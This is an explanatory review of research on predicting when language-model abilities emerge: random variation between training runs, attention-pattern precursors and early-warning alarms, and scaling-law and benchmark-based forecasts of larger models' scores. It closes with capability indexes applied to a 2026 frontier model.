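|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 2% or 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with model size. But if a researcher trains one model at each of the five sizes, there is a 72% chance that the scores will jump once, from 2% to 90%. The position of the jump is partly luck. There is a 29% chance that it falls between sizes 2 and 3, 29% between sizes 3 and 4, 7% between sizes 1 and 2, and 7% between sizes 4 and 5. In nearly all the remaining cases, the scores rise and then fall at a larger size.

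The scoring rule does not create this kind of jump. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two clusters. They also found a real threshold in network size. Networks with fewer than three layers never managed the longer sums. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. An ability can therefore become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which a single training run is likely to reveal it.

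Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the team imitated the process with Qwen2.5, an open family of models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news articles and questions from the MMLU benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

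When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing. The clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test put the chance of so clear a split at less than one in 1,000 if the runs formed a single group. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU questions.

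In this experiment, "success" partly meant relearning to name one of the options, a modest skill that the original model already had. The result shows that clusters can form in a real family of language models, but it is only weak evidence of how often runs would split over a new reasoning ability learned from scratch. Loss on ordinary text showed no clusters, so average performance can be stable while a particular ability depends on luck.

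The same team found that chance can also determine which rule a model learns. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well: moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

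When 90% of the accompanying practice sentences had the more complex structure that favours the correct rule, most six-layer models applied that rule every time, but some never did. This is a small, harmless case of the problem Arvan raised, in which two rules fit the same evidence. The researchers could tell the rules apart because they knew both and could write sentences for which the rules give different results.

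Developers can test a trained model directly, so an inability argument about that model doesn't have to account for chance differences between training runs. A forecast about the next model does. If one run in 20 would learn an ability at a given size, ten runs would all miss it 60% of the time, and developers rarely train even two full-sized models with different seeds. One run's failure to learn the ability is therefore weak evidence that models of that size cannot learn it.

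### Attention patterns that bring an ability with them

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a language model when it gains an ability. The study used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. It covered ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

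The researchers tested four simple abilities, including repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. They used one example for each ability and found the first saved copy of the model that ranked the right token first. They repeated training with different random seeds. On the string task, some runs at the smaller sizes never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, so the abrupt change was not a result of counting only the top choice.

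At the same point in training, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began to follow a recognisable pattern. In the string task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying. To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers recorded them in the saved copy of the model that had just acquired the ability and imposed them on the copy saved immediately before it, without changing the earlier copy's weights. Imposing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance.

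This is strong evidence that the earlier model already had most of what the ability required and was limited by its attention patterns. The experiment also meets one test of a workable research topic, because the researchers changed the behaviour by intervening on its proposed cause. However, the intervention made the ability appear only slightly earlier. After the earliest phase of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the shift was less than 1% of the run.

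The researchers also chose the 16 heads by measuring which ones helped most on the same example. When they compared different examples of the copying task in the largest model, the sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for heads chosen at random. This suggests that the mechanism is partly shared but varies considerably between examples. Examples of the same task could also become solvable at different times, so a benchmark score averaged over many examples may rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

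Artificial tasks allowed a cleaner test, because the researchers knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one task, a model had to predict rows of cells in which each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant cells, it began to learn almost immediately. Longer rows normally meant longer plateaus, but with this bias the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the row length. Adding attention heads also sped up learning, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This may partly explain why larger models learn sooner.

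### Turning a precursor into a forecast

Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model could become dangerous during training. This worry would be less serious if developers could predict the dangerous ability and pause the run before it appeared. A useful alarm must give enough lead time, the interval between the alarm and the ability's appearance, and must rarely go off in runs where the ability never appears.

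A high detection rate does not guarantee early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines alarms that monitor a model as it writes a response and are meant to go off before it gets stuck repeating itself. For one model, Mistral, the alarms caught 99% of failures, but the typical first alarm came after the repetition had begun.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied this standard to the induction transition. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds. The transition came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' equation depends only on the settings, so it would predict the same step for all 30 runs. Howe wanted to predict when the transition would come in each run.

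His precursor was the previous-token head, which an induction head needs in order to work. The alarm went off when a score for how strongly any head in the first layer attended to the previous token reached 0.10. The runs set off the alarm in almost the same order as they later acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the transition, about 15% of the time the runs took to reach it.

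An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, but it detected the transition as it happened, with a median lead of only 50 steps. Small early improvements in the model's behaviour were almost uncorrelated with the transition's timing (−0.03). In these runs, measurements inside the network gave far more warning than measurements of its performance.

To measure false alarms, Howe did 15 training runs in which the ability could not develop. Ten used text with all repetition removed, so that induction had no use, and five used a network with only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

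He then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. If the alarm went off at step 5,000, for example, the forecast was a transition between steps 5,825 and 6,125. The forecasts were right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three blocked runs. Howe had publicly recorded the rule and the pass mark before training these models, so he could not adjust either to fit the results.

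### How the alarm can fail

Howe also designed a language to defeat his own alarm. Previous-token heads are a necessary precursor to induction, but in this language they are also useful without it, because the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. He trained ten networks on a version that blocked induction, and the alarm went off in all ten.

Howe fixed this by requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the model's ability to copy, at the same check as the attention signal. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn induction, the alarm came a median of 1,900 steps beforehand, and the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned it. To design the alarm, Howe had to know what previous-token heads do and how a network might use them for another purpose.

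The forecast that the transition would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm was also sensitive to the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, made the gap between alarm and transition 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the transition, whatever the settings. He therefore changed the forecast to between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right in all five runs of a further blind test.

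The new rule is more robust but less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, it predicts a transition between steps 5,550 and 6,800, a range about four times as wide as the original. Nobody knows why the figure is 84%, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

The study also had too few blocked runs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The appropriate version of the alarm stayed silent in all 33 across the study, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. If a dangerous ability arose in 5% of training runs, a 9% false-alarm rate would mean that nearly two-thirds of alarms were false, even if the alarm never missed a case. A developer might accept that if each alarm only led to closer inspection, but not if it meant abandoning the run.

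Models trained by other people offer some support for the precursor. Howe checked published checkpoints of Pythia and of two generations of OLMo, another open family. In all three, the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy repeated text. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model still lacked the ability, but the next published checkpoint was at 21 billion tokens, so the length of the gap is unknown. All five Pythia models in this part of the study made the transition at about the same point, so Howe could not use them to test whether the alarm distinguishes runs that make the transition early from those that make it late.

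### Looking for stages without knowing the mechanism

Howe's method works only if researchers already know which mechanism to watch. Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training, may avoid this requirement. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a single number that is not tied to any particular ability.

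The number, called the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to work as well as it does. Nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks with ε, in proportion to ε^λ up to a logarithmic factor, where λ is the coefficient. For a network with one weight w and a loss of w², the weight must lie within ε^(1/2) of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is only 1/4. A lower λ means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss much, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

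The theory behind the method suggests why learning might happen in stages. In Bayesian statistics, after n examples, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × (average loss) + λ ln n.

Suppose a complex solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 10 higher. The simple solution is favoured until n reaches about 9,100, when 0.01n overtakes 10 ln n. After that, the balance shifts rapidly to the complex solution. But ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the connection between the two.

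They estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which pairs of tokens are common, and in the second it learned longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. A later study, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), mapped the model's responses to different tokens and showed that the map changed shape as the induction circuit formed.

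The order of the stages agrees with Howe's choice of precursor, and Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries with a method that does not search for either kind of head. But they drew those boundaries after training, using the complete curve, and did not try to forecast anything. A change in λ also indicates only that the network is reorganising, so researchers have to run other tests to find out which ability is involved.

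Howe's grokking experiments are a reason to be cautious about general-purpose warning signs. One signal that required no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting his changes to the training method. He could discover this only because he had included runs in which the network failed to learn.

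### The gap between small models and the frontier

The first obstacle to using such alarms on the most advanced models is that researchers know the mechanism behind very few abilities. They understood induction heads because they could take apart finished models that had them. A developer could do the same for a dangerous ability that an existing model already has, then watch for the mechanism while training the next model. This would not work for an ability that no model has yet acquired or that nobody has thought to look for.

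The successful experiments also involved simple skills in small networks. Howe's models had two layers, and every model in the study by Baherwani and colleagues had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Finding a serious flaw in a piece of software probably draws on many mechanisms, which may form at different times. If so, there would be no single precursor to monitor, and the ability could arrive more gradually. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be less abrupt.

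Calibrating such forecasts would also be expensive for large models. Howe used dozens of runs, including some in which he deliberately blocked the ability, all on a single consumer graphics card. A company usually trains its largest model once. As Howe recommends, it could train a set of small models with and without the data that a dangerous ability requires, but it would then have to assume that the timing carries over to a much larger model with a different training method. Howe's results with the learning rate show how easily that assumption can fail.

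Developers would also need to check their models often. Suppose the induction transition comes after 3 billion tokens and the warning becomes detectable 84% of the way there, at about 2.5 billion. A developer who checked the model every billion tokens would have a roughly even chance of missing the warning.

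## Forecasting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

Alarms of this kind concern when an ability appears within a single training run. A developer planning a new model wants to know, before paying for the run, what score the model will reach on a given test. Developers usually train a series of small models, fit curves to their results and extend the curves to the planned size.

### The two-step method

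Benchmark scores can stay flat and then jump, so forecasters use loss, which changes more regularly, as an intermediate step. Using smaller models, they fit loss against compute and then task score against loss. They combine the two fits to predict a larger model's score from its compute.

The first step can use the formula L = E + A·C^−α, where C is compute. But two models can use the same compute and reach different losses, depending on how the developer divided it between model size and data. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore used the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

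L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here L is the "task loss", the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, divided by the length of the answers in bytes. The second step is an S-shaped curve:

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

As models get stronger, their loss falls and their score rises from about the level of guessing to near 100%. L₀ is the loss at which the curve of score against loss is steepest, k controls how steep it is, and a and b set its lowest and highest points.

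To fit the curves, the team trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones. The largest of the small models used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the forecasts extrapolated to models trained with about 80 and 200 times as much compute.

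PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, provides a worked example. The fitted curves were

L = 405.66/N^0.40 + 10.16/D^0.15 + 0.72

score = 1.00 − 0.46/(1 + e^(−5.03(L − 0.96))).

The smaller target model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The first term is 0.047 and the second is 0.131, so the predicted loss is 0.898. The second formula converts that loss to a score of about 81%. The team's own forecast, made with unrounded parameters, differed from the model's actual score by 0.8 percentage points.

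Across eight multiple-choice tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. On four of the tasks, the errors were about two points or less. These figures may slightly understate the method's error, because the team left out two tasks with noisy results and compared several versions of the method on the same two target models. The errors were larger when the team used the same small models to forecast a third target, with 32 billion parameters and nearly 600 times the compute of the largest small model.

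The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where the forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low. For a developer worried about dangerous abilities, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because the developer may be unprepared for what the model can do.

### How a small error in loss grows

The second curve can magnify a mistake in the first. The table applies the fitted curve for HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the likeliest continuation of a short description:

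| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Score if the true loss is 5% lower | Score if the true loss is 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 32.7% | 28.0% |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 71.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 88.5% |

A 5% error in the loss makes little difference at either end of the curve, where it is nearly flat, but moves the score by about nine points in either direction in the middle. The curve's steepest slope is |a|k/4, which is about 2.3 for HellaSwag, so an error of 0.01 in the loss there shifts the score by about 2.3 points.

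The actual forecasts show the same effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, was off by 18.5%, but the predicted score was off by only 3.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, the error in the loss was half as large, but the score was off by 11 points. This is partly because the fitted curve for ARC-Challenge is more than twice as steep at its steepest point, although errors in the second step also contributed.

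A forecast would be most useful on the steep part of the curve, because that is where a model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, but forecasts are also least reliable there.

Forecasting is harder when the small models show no sign of the ability. Bhagia and colleagues had scored each answer option separately and taken the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. When they instead listed the options in the prompt and asked for a letter, small models did no better than chance. On every task, the 7-billion-parameter model began to improve rapidly after about 70,000 training steps and the larger one after about 20,000.

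The team therefore could not fit a forecast to the small models' results. They had to use checkpoints from the large models' own training, up to about halfway through for one model and a quarter of the way through for the other. From these, they forecast the final MMLU scores to within half a point. The method worked well after the jump but could not have predicted it from the small models.

### From GPT-4 to 2024

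The best-known early forecast is described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. It found that the pass rate, the share of attempts that work, approximately followed

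−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^−k.

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes progress visible at very low pass rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded its forecasts, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

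OpenAI recorded its forecasts in advance, which makes them stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but it published a graph for only one group of problems and gave no figures for the forecast errors. The method used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI included only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once. The forecast therefore covered a skill that the small models already had to some degree.

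OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that is hard to predict. A task called Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI does not report making a forecast for this task, but one that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

OpenAI did not explain its methods in detail, and other researchers soon tried to develop their own. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, focused on measuring very low success rates. Their procedure, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to about 100,000 attempts.

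One proposed formula for the success rate is e^(−cN^−α), where N is model size and c and α are positive constants. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and a model four times as large solves it once in 1,000. The logarithm of the success rate is now 0.6 times what it was. If each further fourfold increase in size multiplies it by 0.6 again, the next three will bring success rates of 1.6%, 8.3% and 22%. An ordinary test would probably miss the rare early successes, so the later rise would look like a jump.

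Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and forecast the largest one's score on HumanEval with a deviation of 0.05%. The forecast covered at most a 1.6-fold increase in size, because one of the smaller models had 1.5 billion parameters, so this precision is less impressive than it sounds. On some tasks, performance improved faster than the standard formula allows, a pattern the team called "accelerated emergence", and the formula's forecasts for those tasks would be too low.

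PassUntil is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests because lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect. Repeated sampling would also require a lot of compute for tasks that take an AI agent hours to attempt.

Other researchers have looked for the loss at which an ability appears. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plotted task scores against general loss for models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and all three fell on the same curve. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2.

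Developers can forecast general loss, so a shared threshold would help them estimate when the next model will cross it. But the researchers found the value of 2.2 only because some of their models had already crossed it. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and none made clear progress on the four harder tests, so those models alone would not have revealed the threshold. The value applies only to models with the same training text and the same way of dividing it into tokens.

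In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used small models that still scored at chance on a task to predict when larger models would be able to do it. They fine-tuned the small models on examples of the task, which made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to the results to estimate how capable a model would have to be to do the task without fine-tuning. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

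A fourfold range would cover a cautious increase in scale, but not the roughly fourteenfold increase in compute between GPT-3's two largest versions. The method is still valuable because it addresses the case where every existing model scores no better than chance and the other methods fail.

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used public ones instead. Their "observational scaling laws" rely on the tendency of scores on different benchmarks to rise together, which means a few underlying capabilities can summarise most of the differences between models. They estimated these capabilities from existing models' benchmark scores and related them to compute and to performance on other tasks. But public models differ in their data and methods as well as in size. Bhagia and colleagues consider forecasts that pool different model families less accurate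 for planning a particular model.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

These successes came from tasks that researchers had chosen, often because they seemed suitable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such tasks are by revisiting 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line when plotted against an exponential transformation of the loss.

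On the other 28 tasks, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend or rose in a sudden breakthrough. Breakthroughs were only one of these five irregular patterns, so the result does not mean that 61% of abilities emerge suddenly. Some of the noise might disappear with larger tests. But many of the irregular tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so a developer cannot assume that a task from such a benchmark will be predictable.

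Whether a task is predictable also depends on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The models trained on RedPajama did better at the same loss on C4 text, but those trained on C4 did better at the same loss on computer code. A forecast based on general loss is therefore safest when the training data stay the same, and developers often change their data between models.

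Multiple-choice tests pose another problem because their scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this effect through each step used to calculate a score.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it gives each of the other three 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. A forecast of the probability of the correct answer cannot distinguish these cases.

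The team examined five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's result tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the team compared this probability with those of the wrong options, the share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. The Brier score had removed some of LaMDA's apparent jumps, but it did not restore predictability here, so a metric that smooths a curve may not make it easier to extrapolate.

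Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because shifts in probability among the wrong options do not cancel out. Such a shift can change the answer to one question but not another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but left open whether anyone could do so accurately.

Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing task loss with a measure that includes the wrong options. The new measure predicted scores better in the second step, as this explanation would suggest, but the complete forecasts became worse. The average error rose from 3.8 to 5.1 points for the smaller target model and from 4.2 to 5.3 for the larger one. The new measure varied too little, so a tiny error in the first step caused a large one in the second. On PIQA, it was 0.69 for a model that guessed and 0.65 for one that got 83%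 of the questions right.

This difficulty comes partly from the multiple-choice format. A request to write a working program includes no list of wrong answers, so OpenAI's and Hu's forecasts for code did not have to account for one. Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are easy to mark, but they may be a poor basis for forecasting dangerous abilities.

### What changed in 2026

Researchers in 2026 found better signals and tested more carefully where forecasts stop working. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have models read expert solutions instead of producing their own. At each token, the researchers record how the model's predictions compare with the expert's text, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still follow a good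 solution to it, so these comparisons can provide a signal while test scores are still zero.

The team combined ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, making 80 "proxy metrics". To test them as forecasts, they used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on:

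| Basis of the forecast | Average error in score | Error on MMLU | Error on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 points | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| General loss | 5.9 points | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Training compute | 5.5 points | 5.8 | 3.6 |

The proxy metrics more than halved the average error, but they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. No single metric was best for every task, so the researchers had to choose one for each, using early checkpoints.

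These forecasts also followed one model through its training rather than using small models to predict a larger one. The study made predictions across model sizes only when it ranked training datasets. Models with 4 million to 90 million parameters helped predict which of two datasets, drawn from a set of 25, would produce the better billion-parameter model. The predictions were correct for more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Such a ranking helps a developer choose data but does not predict how capable the resulting model will be.

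On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues forecast the proxy metrics but not the test scores. They extrapolated to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range. They have not tried the method on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and many of the abilities that worry safety researchers involve such tasks.

A second approach asks what the best models at a given level of compute can do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, including many that developers had refined in post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall on or below:

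boundary = y₀ + H·σ(a + βz), where z = log₁₀(compute).

Here σ is the standard S-shaped curve, y₀ is its floor, and H is its height. At 10^24 FLOPs of pre-training compute, the boundary was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The team fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next, which usually lasted three months. They intended 98% of the new models to score on or below the boundary, and on four of the six benchmarks the actual share was within two percentage points of that. This check measures how often models beat the boundary, not by how much.

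The test compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both groups covered, so it did not extrapolate beyond that range. Accounting for compute also reduced the error less than one might expect. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the boundary's error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

Mathematics did not fit the pattern. In a related analysis that also took release dates into account, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better methods can therefore greatly improve what a model of a given size can do, and a curve fitted to earlier models will not account for them. A developer who relies on such a forecast has to assume that the next model's training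 methods will be similar to the last one's.

The third paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), returns to the first step of the method. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then tested the laws on models with 268 million. Earlier researchers had considered such small models unreliable. The team traced the problem to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate.

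Small models need careful tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who tunes the small models badly may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for the effect of size.

Good tuning extended the forecasts by only about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, small errors in the fit took over, especially errors in the irreducible loss E. Two invented scaling laws illustrate the problem:

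L = 1.0 + 2.0·C^−0.2 and L = 1.5 + 1.5·C^−0.294.

The two laws agree to within about 0.02 as compute C rises from 1 to 10, but at C = 1,000 the first gives a loss of 1.50 and the second 1.70. Only very precise measurements between C = 1 and C = 10 could show which law is right. OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's loss shows that much longer extrapolations can work, but a developer needs good evidence about E before relying on one.

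### Abilities that nobody has named

The methods differ in what a forecaster must have before starting:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Furthest tested forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | A test on which small models beat guessing | Nearly 600 times the compute |
| OpenAI's coding forecast | Problems that every small model sometimes solves | At least 1,000 times the compute |
| PassUntil | An automatic check and occasional successes | At most 1.6 times the model size |
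| Loss threshold | A model that has already crossed it | None |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task | 4 times the compute |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions | 18 times the training steps, in one run |
| Prescriptive scaling | Many models' scores on the test | Later models with similar compute |
| Scaling law for loss alone | No particular task | At least 10,000 times the compute |

Only the last method works without a named ability, and it does not reveal which abilities a model will have. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they reach the same loss. If so, loss is a good way to compare two designs. But a developer who forecasts a lower loss than any existing model has reached cannot tell from that forecast what the new model will be able to do.

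A developer could forecast general capability, for example with observational scaling laws, without having a particular danger in mind. Zhang and colleagues summarised their six benchmarks with three underlying factors, which explained about 95% of the variation between models, but only one of the three rose clearly with compute. To learn what a forecast of that factor implies for, say, designing a pathogen, someone would have to name that ability and find a test for it.

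Forecasting therefore helps only with dangerous abilities that someone has already thought to test for. It would not have helped with an ability like predicting reoffending, which language models had before anyone checked for it.

Proxy metrics require a model only to read a solution once, so a safety team could monitor more tasks than if it had to run a full test of each. For the most dangerous tasks, however, the solutions would themselves be hazardous, and the fine-tuning method would mean training a model to do what its developers fear. Harmless stand-in tasks avoid these problems, but using them assumes that performance on the stand-in and the real task improves together.

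Even for a named ability, the average forecasting error is a poor guide to how much margin a safety claim needs. Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 20% on some test would require new safeguards, and the forecast for the next model is 12%. If the forecast were too low by the average error of four points, the true score would still be below the threshold. If it were too low by as much as the ARC-Challenge forecast was, the true score would be 23%, above the threshold.

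## Measuring a jump at the frontier: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A single test stops being useful for tracking progress once the best models score close to 100% on it, which often happens within months. To compare models over longer periods, researchers combine many tests into a capability index, one number for a model's general ability. In 2026 they used such indexes to examine a disputed jump in capability. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so skilled at attacking software that the company decided not to offer it to the public.

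### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built an index from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, so about 80% of the possible scores were missing. The team handled the gaps with item response theory, the psychologists' model of exam results, which they applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

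score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o (C = 1.77) and GPT-5 (C = 2.65). WinoGrande, a common-sense test, fixes the zero point of the scale, and the other two benchmarks are invented.

| Benchmark | D | α | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
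|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 85% | 93% |
| Medium (invented) | 2.2 | 3 | 22% | 79% |
| Hard (invented) | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Only the medium benchmark separates the two models clearly. In practice, researchers start from the scores and search for the values of C, D and α that fit them best. Two models that have never been run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version of this calculation, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

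Analysts judge a new model by comparing its score with a trend line fitted to the scores and release dates of earlier record-holders. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose the line predicts 2.65 for a certain date and a new model scores 2.88. At that rate, the gap of 0.23 corresponds to 0.23/0.55 = 0.42 years, so the model is about five months ahead of trend. The slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.67, which would put the lead between about four and six months.

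METR's time horizon measures progress more concretely, as the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The two measures agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the time horizon doubles with a rise of about 0.19 units on the other scale, which took the frontier about four months.

An index can also raise false alarms. When the team simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But on average, it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

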